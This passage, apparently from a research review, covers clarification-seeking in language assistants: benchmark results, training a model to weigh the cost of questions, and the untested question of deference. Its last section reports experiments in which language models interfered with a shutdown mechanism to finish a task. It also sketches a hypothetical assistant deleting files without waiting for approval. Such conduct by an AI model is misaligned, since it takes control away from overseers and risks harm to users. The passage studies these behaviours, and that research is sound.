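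GPT-5.4 usually started the task after one or two turns and found the right product 13% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller open model, talked for six to eight turns but reached only 16%, so talking longer wasn't enough. Qwen3.5-35B had the best shopping result, at 54%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best programming result, at 61%.

People did better, but on an easier version of the problem. Fifty participants took the assistant's place for five products, with more concrete opening requests, and found the right product 48% of the time. On the same products, the median model reached about 25% and the best, GLM-5.1, reached 37%. The 11-point lead over GLM-5.1 has a standard error of about 9 points, so it is only weak evidence that people are better than the best model. Results varied greatly between products. Half of the 14 models found the right dog treats every time, and 13 never found the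 right travel mug.

In a further test, models ranked the products after reading transcripts of conversations led by people, and their median score rose to 49.5%. The typical model could work out what the user wanted from good questions and answers, but its own conversations hadn't produced the information it needed. An assistant may therefore reason well about the evidence it has but still be poor at gathering more.

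Real people also played the user with three of the models. The models found the task 41% of the time with real people, compared with 42% with the simulated user. These people described tasks they had already completed, so they knew what they wanted, and the comparison couldn't test the simulated user on the vague requests that produced the lowest scores.

Dai and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on the shopping task. Its success rate on vague requests rose from 15% to 20% after training on example conversations, and to 24% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also reduced the share of conversations in which it confidently chose the wrong product from 53% to 19%. But in 58% of conversations, it chose a wrong product while uncertain, when another question might have helped. On the products from the human study, the trained model's success rate was 27.5%, about the same as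 the 26.6% before training.

### Training a model when to ask

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, make the cost of a question part of the assistant's instructions. One language model plays a user whose question has several possible meanings, and only the user knows which one is intended. The assistant can guess, list several answers or ask a question. Its reward is

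R = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the answer)

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and the assistant knows α and β. If a question would raise its expected accuracy by 10 points, it should ask when α is 2 but not when α is 20. The penalty on words also means that a long list like Gemini's is no longer an easy way to succeed. The game has a hidden goal and a shared reward, as an assistance game does, although Berant and colleagues don't call it one. Because the model of the user is fixed, the assistant is trained towards a best response to it.

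They trained the assistant, Gemma 2 9B, on its own best conversations. This could easily have taught it to guess. If a user asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, she may mean the men's or the women's team. An assistant that guesses the men's team gets a perfect score whenever the guess is right, and those conversations look better than ones in which it asks a clarifying question. So the researchers first found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across all the possible meanings, then trained the assistant only on conversations that followed it.

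Three rounds of this were enough to make the assistant respond to the cost. The figures are for AmbigQA, a set of general-knowledge questions:

| Assistant | Asks at α = 0 | Asks at α = 2 | Asks at α = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B after training | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructions only | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, instructions only | 34% | 30% | 22% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked clarifying questions more often as the penalty for asking rose, when it should have asked less often. Gemini 3 Flash did ask less often, but it listed several answers so often that its reward on ambiguous questions was still far lower than the trained assistant's. The trained assistant also adjusted sensibly to penalties it hadn't seen in training. On ambiguous questions about financial documents, its accuracy was 66, compared with 52 for direct answers.

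The assistant could ask only one question per conversation, and its answer ended the game, so it never had to weigh asking a question against being corrected later. Training has a practical advantage over REVOIR, which used about four times as much text as ReAct even with its smallest budget. But with REVOIR, a designer can read the intents and values that led to a question, while the trained assistant produces only the question.

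Training alone isn't sufficient. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapted the fine-tuning method from the household task to CondAmbigQA. The resulting assistant asked two or three questions and still answered less accurately than a model that never asked any. The method trains the assistant to imitate a model that already knows the right answer, and the adaptation may have been poor.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) describes a simpler approach that needs no training or simulation. The model outputs two scores, one for its confidence in its next action and one for how incomplete the request seems. If the second score passes a threshold, the assistant asks a clarifying question. Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in two benchmarks and measured how reliably the assistants asked questions on those tasks and not on the others. In a simulated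 household, using two scores instead of a single confidence score improved a combined measure of precision and recall by 73%, averaged over five models.

That measure counts a question as correct whenever a detail is missing. In an assistance game, a question is correct only if the missing detail also affects what the assistant should do. A request for a shirt that doesn't specify a colour is incomplete, but the assistant has no reason to ask about colour if the shop has only white shirts.

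*GTAlign* (2025) has the model write out payoffs for answering, asking or doing both before it chooses. But it gives the user and the model separate payoffs, which include the user's effort and the model's use of compute. The assistant's interests can therefore differ from the user's, unlike in an assistance game, where both share one reward.

### Deference remains untested

None of these experiments let the user shut the assistant down against its current plan. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a test of deference or shutdown in a language assistant built on an assistance game.

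REVOIR comes closest in form, because its user can reject an answer and end the conversation. But she ends it when she is satisfied, after the assistant has earned its reward. A rejection leads to another attempt, so the assistant has good reason to accept the rejection, as the Minecraft assistant did when someone broke a misplaced block.

REVOIR's shortcuts could also weaken deference if someone added a switch. Suppose the assistant is about to run a script that clears out old files, and all five intents on its list are different reasons to run it. Every simulated user would approve, so waiting for approval would have no value, and even a tiny penalty for waiting would make the assistant go ahead. The real user may need one of those files, and her objection would be most useful when the list has left out something like this.

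The theory is more developed than the experiments. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, in which the assistant can block or cause its own shutdown. One requirement is that the human's preferences about the task and her preferences about the switch don't depend on each other. Neither this paper nor Nayebi's work on the off-switch game with messages includes a test on a language model.

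*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some ordinary language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. Those models weren't solving an assistance game, so the result doesn't count against the off-switch theorem.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* comes closest to testing deference, though its method doesn't infer the user's goal. Its assistant learns to hand control back when an important decision comes up. A simulated programmer's success rate on hard coding problems was on average 192% higher with this assistant than with one trained by imitation. But the programmer wanted help throughout, so the experiment measured when the assistant stepped aside on its own and didn't test whether it would stop when told to.
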